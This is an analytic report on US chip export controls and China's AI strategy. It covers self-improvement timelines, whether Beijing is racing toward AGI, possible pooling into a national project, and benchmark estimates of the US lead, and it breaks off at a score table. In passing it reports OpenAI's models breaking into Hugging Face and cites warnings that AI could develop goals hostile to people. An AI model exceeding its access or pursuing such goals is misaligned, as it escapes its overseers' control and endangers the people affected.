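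The gradual view is more plausible if AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. Thomas Kwa, who also works at METR, has modelled this for programming. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding would at most double their output. Progress could also slow because each new improvement takes more work to find, and experiments would still be limited by the number of chips available.

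So far there is little sign of such limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But the study covers only one year at one company, and diminishing returns may take longer to appear.

Even very fast self-improvement might not be decisive if the other country can follow soon enough. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). If it takes a year to get from an automated AI researcher to superintelligence, the American leader could be three quarters of the way there before a Chinese developer started. Nine months would be only a small part of the process if it takes ten years. The evidence from 2026 makes fast self-improvement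 more likely than it seemed a year ago, but nobody has yet observed full self-improvement.

### Observations that should change the estimate

The most useful new evidence would be a study at OpenAI or Google like METR's. If outsiders found that research there had also roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, early arrival would look more likely and the case for the controls would be stronger. If Anthropic's rate of improvement fell back toward its 2024 level during 2027, the later forecasts would deserve more weight. If 2028 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the AI Futures Project's November methods will all have given dates that were too early.

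Surveys of AI company staff should count for less. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on one, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The twelvefold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff therefore adds only a little to METR's own measurements.

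One sign of whether self-improvement will be decisive is whether the speed-up itself keeps growing. A rise from 1.7 to 3 without a matching jump in compute would suggest that the gains are compounding. If the speed-up stayed near 2 while models kept improving, that would suggest a bottleneck and favour the gradual view.

In China, the numbers to watch are SMIC's yield and the share of its capacity that goes to AI chips. Output near 1.2 million Ascends in 2027 would make Rhodium's seventeenfold gap more likely under strict enforcement, while output near 6 million would make a fivefold gap more likely if China also had enough memory. Rapid growth would probably not last if new Huawei chips still contained stockpiled Korean memory in 2027, but it might last if CXMT were supplying HBM3 in large quantities.

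These signs of Chinese success should weaken the case for using export controls to gain time, but mainly among people who expect very capable AI in the 2030s or later. For someone who expects decisive AI self-improvement in 2027 or 2028, a Chinese chip factory that reaches good yields in 2030 will be too late to make much difference.

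## Whether China is racing toward AGI

If very capable AI could arrive as early as 2027, much depends on whether China is trying to build it first. "China" here includes the Communist Party's leaders, the companies that would have to build AGI, and the banks and ministries that would have to help pay for it. A company founder who wants to build AGI may not have the chips to attempt it, and a government can praise AGI in a plan while spending its money on factory robots.

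In the sense that matters for chip controls, a country is racing if it is trying to reach AGI before its rival and will sacrifice other things, such as money or caution, to do so. People in the field call someone "AGI-pilled" if they believe AI will probably surpass humans at essentially all mental work within years rather than decades. A government that doesn't believe this may still fund AGI research without hurrying, as governments have funded fusion power for decades.

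### What the Party leadership wants

The most direct official statement is one line in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which includes a call to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and for years that was the safer translation. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that it no longer is, because the plan mentions general-purpose models separately.

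Still, "explore" is a mild instruction. In the same sentence, the plan also encourages work on AI agents, robots and swarms, and its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

The leadership has put much more weight on AI Plus, a programme to spread the use of AI across the economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025 with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It covers science, industry, consumer goods and government. In ChinaTalk's early 2025 debate between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic, the Skeptic translated an earlier version of the programme as "AI + literally anything but AGI". Around the same time, Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads science policy, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

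The Jamestown Foundation, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, by contrast reads the official documents as evidence that China is pursuing AGI. It argues that wide use of AI and frontier research support each other, because use brings in money and keeps the Party popular, while research may one day give China an AGI of its own. It traces the aim to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed theory for "general artificial intelligence" as a research topic. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

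Some of Jamestown's evidence is weak. It counts a 2018 speech by Xi as a blueprint for AGI, though it concedes that he didn't use the term. The passages it quotes from the AI Plus document are about agents, foundation models and "AI-native enterprises", which a country would want whether or not it believed in AGI. The local evidence is stronger. The city of Beijing helped set up an institute for AGI in 2020, and in 2023 it adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Nearly the same words appeared in the national plan three years later, so the idea seems to be moving from local to national policy.

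The term "AGI" can lose much of its meaning inside China's bureaucracy. After the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 (AGI) in spring 2023, *People's Daily* explained that this meant systems that can do many tasks rather than specialised ones. The industry ministry then made "AGI" a focus of a funding round, alongside the Metaverse. The projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters about a hundred times that size.

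The Wire China has called it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deploying AI means China doesn't take AGI seriously. That's fair, since a government can want both, but it isn't evidence that China is racing toward AGI.

In 2026, Xi said China should have both speed and safety in AI. At the World AI Conference in July, he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website said that "stability without speed is stagnation" and that speed without stability is reckless. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including one to the regime itself, but Beijing rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Chinese leaders worry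 less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart.

That worry has already delayed Chinese companies. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and let the public use it.

### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, it said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

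Readers disagree about how much the *Qiushi* article's warning commits anyone to. The Party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials, so others can more safely repeat a warning published there. But the journal also publishes articles that don't announce policy, and some readers may take this one as the editors' own view.

They also differ over the key phrase. In English, an "intelligence explosion" usually means AI improving itself faster and faster until it is far more capable than people. Some Chinese readers take the original, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could describe any sudden jump in ability. The strict reading would mean that the Party's main journal has adopted the idea behind much American talk of a race, while the loose one would mean it has only stated an existing worry more strongly.

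The worry predates the November article. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, and cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance. Zhong called for faster governance but firmly opposed refusing to develop AI. The November article doesn't call for slowing down either. It came out three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so the editors may partly have had an American audience in mind.

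Chinese state media sometimes publish the views of people who want slower AI development. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety should come first. It ran under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.

The *Qiushi* article is evidence that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about what they'll do. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has a reason to be careful and also a reason to reach it first, and several American executives accept both.

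### What the companies want

The companies' intentions are clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." In 2025 he said the company was betting on three routes: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and other inputs as well as text. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu held a summit in Beijing named AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent.

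Chinese executives have commercial reasons to talk like this, as American ones do. Wu has said that half of the world's GDP is wages, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his route to AGI in an interview just before the company went public. Some of China's best-known technology bosses don't talk this way. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's best AI is far from AGI, and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei has said that China should concentrate on practical problems.

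Their statements about recursive self-improvement matter more, because the shortest forecasts depend on it. American labs expect it to start with coding. Zhang describes a slower process, in which a company builds a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then gives it hands and feet. The model acts, trains on the results and tries again.

Wu similarly argues that AI can't sustain a self-improvement loop on existing data alone, because those data contain only what people have already expressed. It has to keep learning from the physical world. In his account, it would eventually also build its own training systems and upgrade its own design. A loop that includes robots and factories can't run as fast as one inside a data centre. If Chinese companies were attempting only this, there would be little reason to fear a Chinese intelligence explosion in 2027.

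But they are also attempting the American version. According to jacquesthibs, by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In February the start-up MiniMax claimed that AI generated 80% of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system fed records of its own work back into training and discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days.

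Neither MiniMax nor the Shanghai institute mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating code is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. But the omission means that a foreign analyst who searches Chinese speeches for Silicon Valley's terms will miss some of the relevant work.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect human-level AI but not AI far beyond it. (Wu is an exception, at least in what he says.) If that's right, it's not very reassuring. A company that expects its models to stop at roughly human ability may see little need for precautions while it teaches them to improve themselves.

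### What China is spending

A race to AGI as American companies understand it would show up in spending, and the spending gap between the US and China is very large. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. It gives no matching total for China, so the comparison has to rely on individual commitments.

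In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to invest 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years, which ChinaTalk described as the largest such investment ever by a private Chinese company. That is about $17.5 billion a year, roughly a ninth of what each of the four American companies will spend on average in 2026. Alibaba may be spending more by now. The Bank of China promised another 1 trillion yuan over five years, or $28 billion a year, but that has to cover chips, robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. Together, the two pledges average about 7% of the four American companies' combined spending for 2026.

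Brookings thinks Chinese companies are mostly competing on efficiency, adoption and AI in physical products rather than racing toward AGI. They have done well in all three. Alibaba stores its models' weights at lower precision, which can halve the memory needed to run them. Developers have downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, and robot makers such as Unitree are trying to produce thousands of humanoids.

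Work on efficiency isn't really evidence against an AGI race, because a company that wanted AGI and couldn't buy enough chips would work on efficiency first. Work on adoption and robots is better evidence, because it takes engineers and chips away from training larger models. Strong releases such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 show what Chinese companies can do with limited compute, but they are weak evidence of how much compute the country would commit to AGI.

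### Whether China lacks chips or conviction

China may concentrate on applications only because it has no choice. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that Chinese companies would build the clusters if they had the chips. Brookings partly agrees, attributing the focus on applications to export controls and a shortage of money as well as government policy.

Writing in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei (2026) listed dependence on others for advanced training chips first among China's technical bottlenecks. Yang argued that the foreign blockade, combined with enormous demand at home, could free China from the Western habit of piling up compute and electricity and lead it to a path that suits its own strengths, which include plentiful power, a complete industrial base and millions of factories in which to try things out. This may be good strategy, but a country that couldn't get the chips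 would make the same argument.

The history suggests that China's focus on applied AI is more a choice than a result of chip controls. Beijing was already concentrating on facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation before October 2022, when its companies could buy whatever Nvidia sold. Its AI "megaproject" at the time spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small projects. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because hardly any government was thinking about AGI before ChatGPT.

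China's use of its existing chips is also odd for a country in a race. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for ten clusters of 100,000. Their owners spread them across many small sites and left a lot of them underused. Some were probably too weak or too varied to work well together, but a government racing toward AGI would at least have tried to bring the good ones together.

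The best evidence so far on whether China is racing toward AGI is Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s that Washington approved. About 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong by November, enough for six very large clusters. If China's leaders expected AGI in two or three years and thought the first country to reach it would win for good, they would surely have let the chips in. They chose to protect China's own chip industry instead, which makes sense only if they expect the contest to last long enough for Chinese chip factories to matter.

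So choice explains the government's behaviour better than scarcity does. But the companies do face a chip shortage, for which Beijing is now partly responsible. Several of them bought H200s as soon as both governments allowed it, and at least some would probably train much larger models if they could.

Over time, a chip shortage can also change what companies believe about AGI. Qian suggests that companies short of chips have a strong incentive to adopt theories of AGI in which robots and factories matter more than compute, and that the shortage, policy and sincere belief have probably developed together. Engineers who have spent four years on such a theory might not abandon it as soon as they can get more chips.

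### Why the answer cuts both ways

Whether China is racing toward AGI doesn't by itself determine whether export controls are pointless or essential. Some invented numbers for the harm that Chinese AI development might do to safety show why.

**Illustrative harm to safety**

| | China has plenty of chips | Controls limit its chips |
|---|---|---|
| China is racing | 20 | 10 |
| China isn't racing | 4 | 2 |

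If China is already racing, the controls prevent 10 units of harm. If it isn't, they reduce the harm from 4 units to 2, unless they provoke a race, which would raise it to 10. With these numbers, controls on a China that isn't racing do more good than harm if the chance of provoking a race is below one in four. That chance may be rising, now that the Chinese leadership's theory journal is discussing an intelligence explosion.

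A late start could be especially dangerous. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Qian quotes, fears that if Beijing becomes convinced of AGI's importance, it will suffer more for having come to the idea late. A government that decided in 2028 that AGI was decisive, while far behind and short of chips, would have a strong reason to skip safety tests.

The table also assumes that easing the controls wouldn't itself start a race. On the scarcity view, it could, because only the chip shortage keeps Chinese companies from racing. Harm would then rise from 2 to 20. Anyone who thinks a lack of chips is the main thing holding China back has more reason to support the controls, even if they agree that China isn't racing today. People who think Beijing wants other things should expect less harm from selling it chips and less benefit from refusing.

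Whether China is racing also affects how long the United States could slow down without a treaty before losing its lead. If Chinese developers were nine months behind and working as fast as they could, American companies could pause for nine months before the Chinese caught up. If the Chinese were advancing at half that speed, the pause could last eighteen months. A slowdown without a treaty would therefore be easier if China isn't racing, though it would also depend less on chip controls.

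### What a Chinese race would look like

A change in the Chinese government's policy on foreign chips would be the sign to take most seriously. If Beijing suddenly let in the H200s from Hong Kong and told companies to buy more, despite the harm to Huawei, that would suggest it expected AGI sooner than before. If it keeps blocking them through 2027, a near-term race looks less likely, regardless of what officials say in speeches.

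Where the chips go matters as much as how many there are. ChinaTalk wrote in 2025 that it would change its view if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and changed their public tone. If the state's data centre plan produces a few enormous sites for training, that would point toward a race, while many modest sites for running finished models would point away from one.

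Official language deserves some weight when it comes with money or deadlines. Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state research academy, wrote in *Qiushi* in May that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for the country, but Chinese leaders have talked about AI this way since at least 2018. A ministry document that gave the five-year plan's line on AGI a budget and a target date would be new. If officials instead said the line meant general-purpose AI, as *People's Daily* did in 2023, the estimated likelihood that China is racing toward AGI should go down.

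If Xi or the Politburo repeated *Qiushi*'s warning about an intelligence explosion, that would also be evidence that Beijing believes in very powerful AI, but it would be evidence of a race only if orders to move faster came with it. Longer safety reviews for the most capable models would suggest that the warning had made Beijing more cautious. It would be a bad sign if regulators instead began waiving the reviews that once held up Baidu, because the Party rarely gives up control over what the public can use.

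Whether Chinese companies are racing toward AGI depends a lot on whether Zhipu's "fully self-training" model works. If Chinese labs showed that AI was doing most of their research, and put most of their compute into that research rather than into serving customers, they would be racing even if none of them called it that. Tighter chip controls would then slow them more, because compute limits how much research AI can do.

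## Whether chip scarcity pushes China toward a single national AI project

Chip controls could change who builds advanced AI in China as well as how quickly. If private companies can't get enough chips to keep up, Beijing might set up a national project, a single state-directed programme that pools the country's chips, researchers and money to build frontier AI.

### How scarcity could lead to pooling

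When chips are scarce and split among rival companies, no single company may have enough to train a frontier model, even if the country as a whole does. The government then has a reason to take control of the chips and give them to one developer. CSIS argues that China's total number of chips therefore matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them in one lab to match the Americans, and it expects Beijing to try to do so.

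A rough example shows when a single project would make sense. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025. The other numbers are invented. Suppose that 2 million of these chips are good enough for frontier training and that five companies own equal shares. Suppose also that each company can use only a quarter of its chips for a single training run, because it needs the rest to serve customers and run experiments. One company can then use 100,000 chips for a run, and the five together can use 500,000.

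| Chips needed for a frontier run | One company (100,000) | Five companies pooled (500,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Enough | Enough |
| 300,000 | Too few | Enough |
| 1 million | Too few | Too few |

Pooling chips in a national project helps only if a frontier training run needs more chips than any one company can spare but no more than the whole country can. Tighter controls therefore don't always increase the pressure to pool. If they halved China's stock of chips, the country could spare only 250,000, and a run that needed 300,000 would be out of reach even with a national project.

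Companies also have other ways to manage a 300,000-chip run. One could use only the 100,000 chips it has for training and run them three times as long, for example nine months instead of three. It could divert chips from serving customers, since it owns 400,000 in total. Or three of the five companies could form a joint venture. The state has to step in only if rivals won't cooperate and no company can tolerate either the delay or the loss of customers.

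The example treats all chips as identical, which makes pooling look more effective than it would be. A real pool would mix Nvidia chips with several generations of Huawei's, and some performance would be lost in making them work together. According to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, has been working on this problem with Huawei.

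Renting chips abroad relieves the shortage without requiring Chinese companies to pool chips at home. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July that Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips accessed through offshore partners (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). The American rule on remote access threatens that arrangement, so the pressure to pool chips at home could be greater in 2027 than in 2026.

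### The $295 billion plan

The largest known step toward pooling compute is a draft plan for a national network of data centres. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported on June 9, 2026 that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was working on the plan with other agencies. They planned to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. The planners hoped to connect the country's scattered sites by 2028.

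The plan was still in "early discussions", and Bloomberg's sources said the details could change. Officials had already projected the same headline figure in January 2025, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). That total works out to about $60 billion a year, or 8% of the $760 billion that Trivium expected the big American cloud companies to spend in 2026.

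Reports differ on who would pay. Bloomberg's sources expected most of the money to come from government bonds and state investment funds. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026), an explainer on the wider infrastructure programme that includes the plan, predicted that computing would rely mainly on corporate investment. The source of funding affects how far the state could centralise computing, because companies that pay for data centres will want to use them. Bloomberg's figure leaves out spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it was unclear how their data centres would fit into the network.

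So far, the state has pooled compute to rent it out. A national platform is connecting computing resources across 31 provincial-level regions, and its marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The platform helps many companies each get a little more compute, whereas a national project would take compute from many companies and give it to one.

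Chip scarcity is also only part of the reason for the network. MERICS links it partly to US export controls but dates the infrastructure programme behind it to 2021, a year before the controls began. Osaji (2026) gives another reason in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*. Local governments were rushing to build data centres without a realistic idea of demand or electricity supply, so Beijing took control of where they could be built and tried to fill the idle ones.

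The 80% target would worsen the shortage in the short run because it would largely exclude Nvidia's chips. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) notes that China might not be able to produce enough chips to meet the timetable.

### Control over chips, researchers and models

Beijing already decides which companies can import Nvidia's chips. In July 2026 it told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000 chips. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

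Beijing didn't take that good opportunity to favour one developer. It split the first deliveries evenly between ByteDance and Tencent, Moon (2026) reported in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. If Beijing had given all 200,000 chips to one lab, that lab would have had twice as many as CSIS counted in the leading American training runs when it made its projection. Dividing them among rivals helped each company a little but brought none of them near the frontier.

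The government has also restricted AI researchers' travel. Bloomberg reported in May that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). By the end of that month, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission even for short holidays, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

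These travel limits would help a national project, but officials seem to have adopted them to stop leaks. Their worries grew after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. AI researchers at private firms now face similar limits, though those firms still compete with each other.

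Beijing may limit exports of Chinese models as well. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. On October 16, the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would completely ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of AI agents used in defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

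Less than a week later, a social media account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing therefore seems to want a say over which models are released abroad, without closing all of them. Heads of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues in July that they were under no government pressure to keep their weights private, though they may not have known what officials were planning.

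### Many labs and no merger

There is no sign that Beijing has ordered its leading labs to merge. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. In October, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three more big companies from other parts of the tech industry had started building models from scratch. New companies would be unlikely to enter the field if scarcity were already forcing China's AI companies together.

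Haiqing Yu calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism" in *China's Approach to AI* (2026). In Yu's account, the state supplies energy, data centres, trained people and a protected market for domestic chips, and companies compete with one another using that support. Provinces and cities also compete to attract AI firms. On this view, the $295 billion plan and the computing marketplace expand the state's support for competing companies, while a single national project would break with how China has developed AI so far.

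Some evidence does point toward a single national project. Graylin and colleagues saw far fewer models at the 2026 conference than the hundred or more shown a year earlier. They also report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that investors expect the state to support it. But Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang Wenfeng led DeepSeek's funding round himself and kept control of the company. Weak companies normally drop out of crowded markets in Chinese industries, and this can leave several strong rivals.

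The controls have probably done more to unify chipmaking in China than AI model development. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that they are producing a "more unified, urgent" national effort in chipmaking. Chipmakers and toolmakers gain from working together because they depend on one another, while model developers sell competing products and gain much less.

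### "Two bombs, one satellite"

People who want a national AI project in China have a precedent in "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and, in 1970, its first satellite. The programme succeeded even though the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, which makes it an attractive model for a country under export controls. MERICS quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and a delegate to China's top political advisory body, who complained that a "battle of a hundred models" had spread compute too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams like those of the bomb programme.

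The comparison with China's nuclear bomb project fits AI badly. The state was the bomb's only customer, and it already employed the scientists and owned the factories. Today's leading AI researchers mostly work for private companies with paying users. Many of those users are abroad, where state ownership can put customers off. The bomb's designers also knew that a bomb was possible, because other countries had built one. Nobody knows which methods will lead to AGI, so a single project could spend years on the wrong one with no domestic rival to show its mistake.

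A few bombs also remain a deterrent when another country builds more, whereas AI developers need ever more chips to stay at the frontier. Pooling gives China a one-time increase in the chips it can put into a single run, fivefold in the example above. If the number of chips in a frontier run doubled every year, it would outgrow that increase in a little over two years. CSIS thinks pooling could work for now but expects it to fail once a run takes millions of chips.

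The Chinese government has centralised too much before. CSIS recounts that in 2018 the Ministry of Science and Technology took over work from 15 other state organisations and was slowed by administrative work. The government moved much of the work it had taken over elsewhere in 2023.

### What a national project would mean for safety

With a national project, a safety agreement would have to bind fewer developers. If each of five Chinese labs had an independent 10% chance of secretly breaking a limit on training, the chance that at least one did would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single lab. But the real advantage is probably smaller, because the Party can already give orders to private companies, and a state project that broke the limit would have the state's help in hiding it.

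A single national project would probably improve security. One guarded site is easier to protect from theft than dozens of companies, and a national project would be unlikely to publish its weights, so its models would be harder for terrorists to get. It might also have more compute for safety tests, though it's unclear whether it would spend the extra compute that way. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that labs short of compute are more likely to cut corners.

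Secrecy is the main danger. Foreign researchers can currently download and examine many Chinese models, as US government testers did with DeepSeek's, but they could not do that with a secret project's models. CSIS suggests that China might hide large clusters at sites that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, and that Americans might not learn of a major advance for a year or two. Washington would then have to guess how close China was, and it would have good reason to assume the worst.

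Military control would add to that fear, since a project run by the armed forces would look like a bid for dominance whatever its purpose. Military control could also weaken precautions inside China. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as regulatory compliance, and that regulators care mainly about controlling information. Some separate safety institutions pay more attention to the risk of losing control of AI, but a secret military project might shut them out.

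A national project therefore looks worse for safety than competing labs, at least until the United States and China reach an agreement. After that, having one developer to inspect could help. But Beijing could merge its labs as part of the agreement, so pushing it to merge them earlier gains little. If the controls do push China toward a national project, that is a drawback to weigh against any time the controls gain.

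### Signs of centralisation and of its cause

Beijing would be centralising if it gave one developer most of a large batch of chips, such as the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, or made companies lend their chips to a rival. Another sign would be well-known researchers from several companies moving to one institute and no longer publishing. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created in 2023, might organise such a project. Its head, Ding Xuexiang, also leads a group that approves mergers and directs research money in the chip industry, according to CSIS. A larger state shareholding in DeepSeek would be weaker evidence of centralisation, unless Liang lost control or the company stopped releasing its weights.

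The timing of any move to a single project would help show whether scarcity caused it. If the US rule on remote access cuts Chinese companies off from foreign chips in 2027, their models fall further behind, and Beijing then pools the remaining chips, scarcity will be the likely cause. If the companies lose access to those foreign chips and Beijing still leaves them to compete, scarcity pushes China only weakly toward a single project.

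Causes other than chip scarcity would look more likely if Beijing centralised AI development after Chinese chips had become plentiful, straight after a major leak or an AI-driven cyberattack, or while it was still keeping out Nvidia's H200 chips.

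## How large the US lead is and how quickly it is copied

Chip controls can gain time only if the United States has a lead and keeps it. In 2026, estimates of that lead ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months, partly because people measure it differently.

### Turning test scores into months

Testers give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They then take the best Chinese model, find the earliest American model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases.

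Epoch AI, a research group, measures the gap between American and Chinese models with an index built from many tests. It found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was largest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and it was never less than four months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method that psychologists use for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

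1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model therefore has a 50% chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its charts, 400 extra points of ability multiply a model's odds of success by ten, which raises a 50% chance to 91%.

Scores rarely match exactly, so the measured lag depends on which American model testers choose for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, 153.5. K2.6 was therefore eight months behind GPT-5 or five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 instead fits a smooth line through each country's scores and measures the distance between the lines.

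Epoch's estimates of the lag in early 2026 range from four to about seven months, depending on the method. They compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, but this is nearly the same as comparing US and Chinese models because most leading Chinese models are open. From January to late May, open models were four months behind on average, counting an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that the best models have gained since late 2024.

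### GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

In the spring of 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. Zhipu's GLM 5.2, released on June 16, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level in cyberattack skills with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute got similar results for cyber skills, finding that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026).

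After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, some people concluded that the US lead had almost disappeared. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to get so close for another six months. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, published by Flanders-China, reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to GPT-5.5, which was then less than three months old.

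K3 did much worse at cyberattacks than the best American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. In another test, with 41 flaws in the software behind Chrome, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models managed it about 20 times.

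Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind overall, and his best guess was six. That seems about right for the summer of 2026, though American companies have since released stronger models that none of these estimates covers.

### What the scores miss

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests. CAISI also uses a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. GLM 5.2 looks much weaker on PortBench.

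**Scores in CAISI's assessment of GLM 5.2 (%)**

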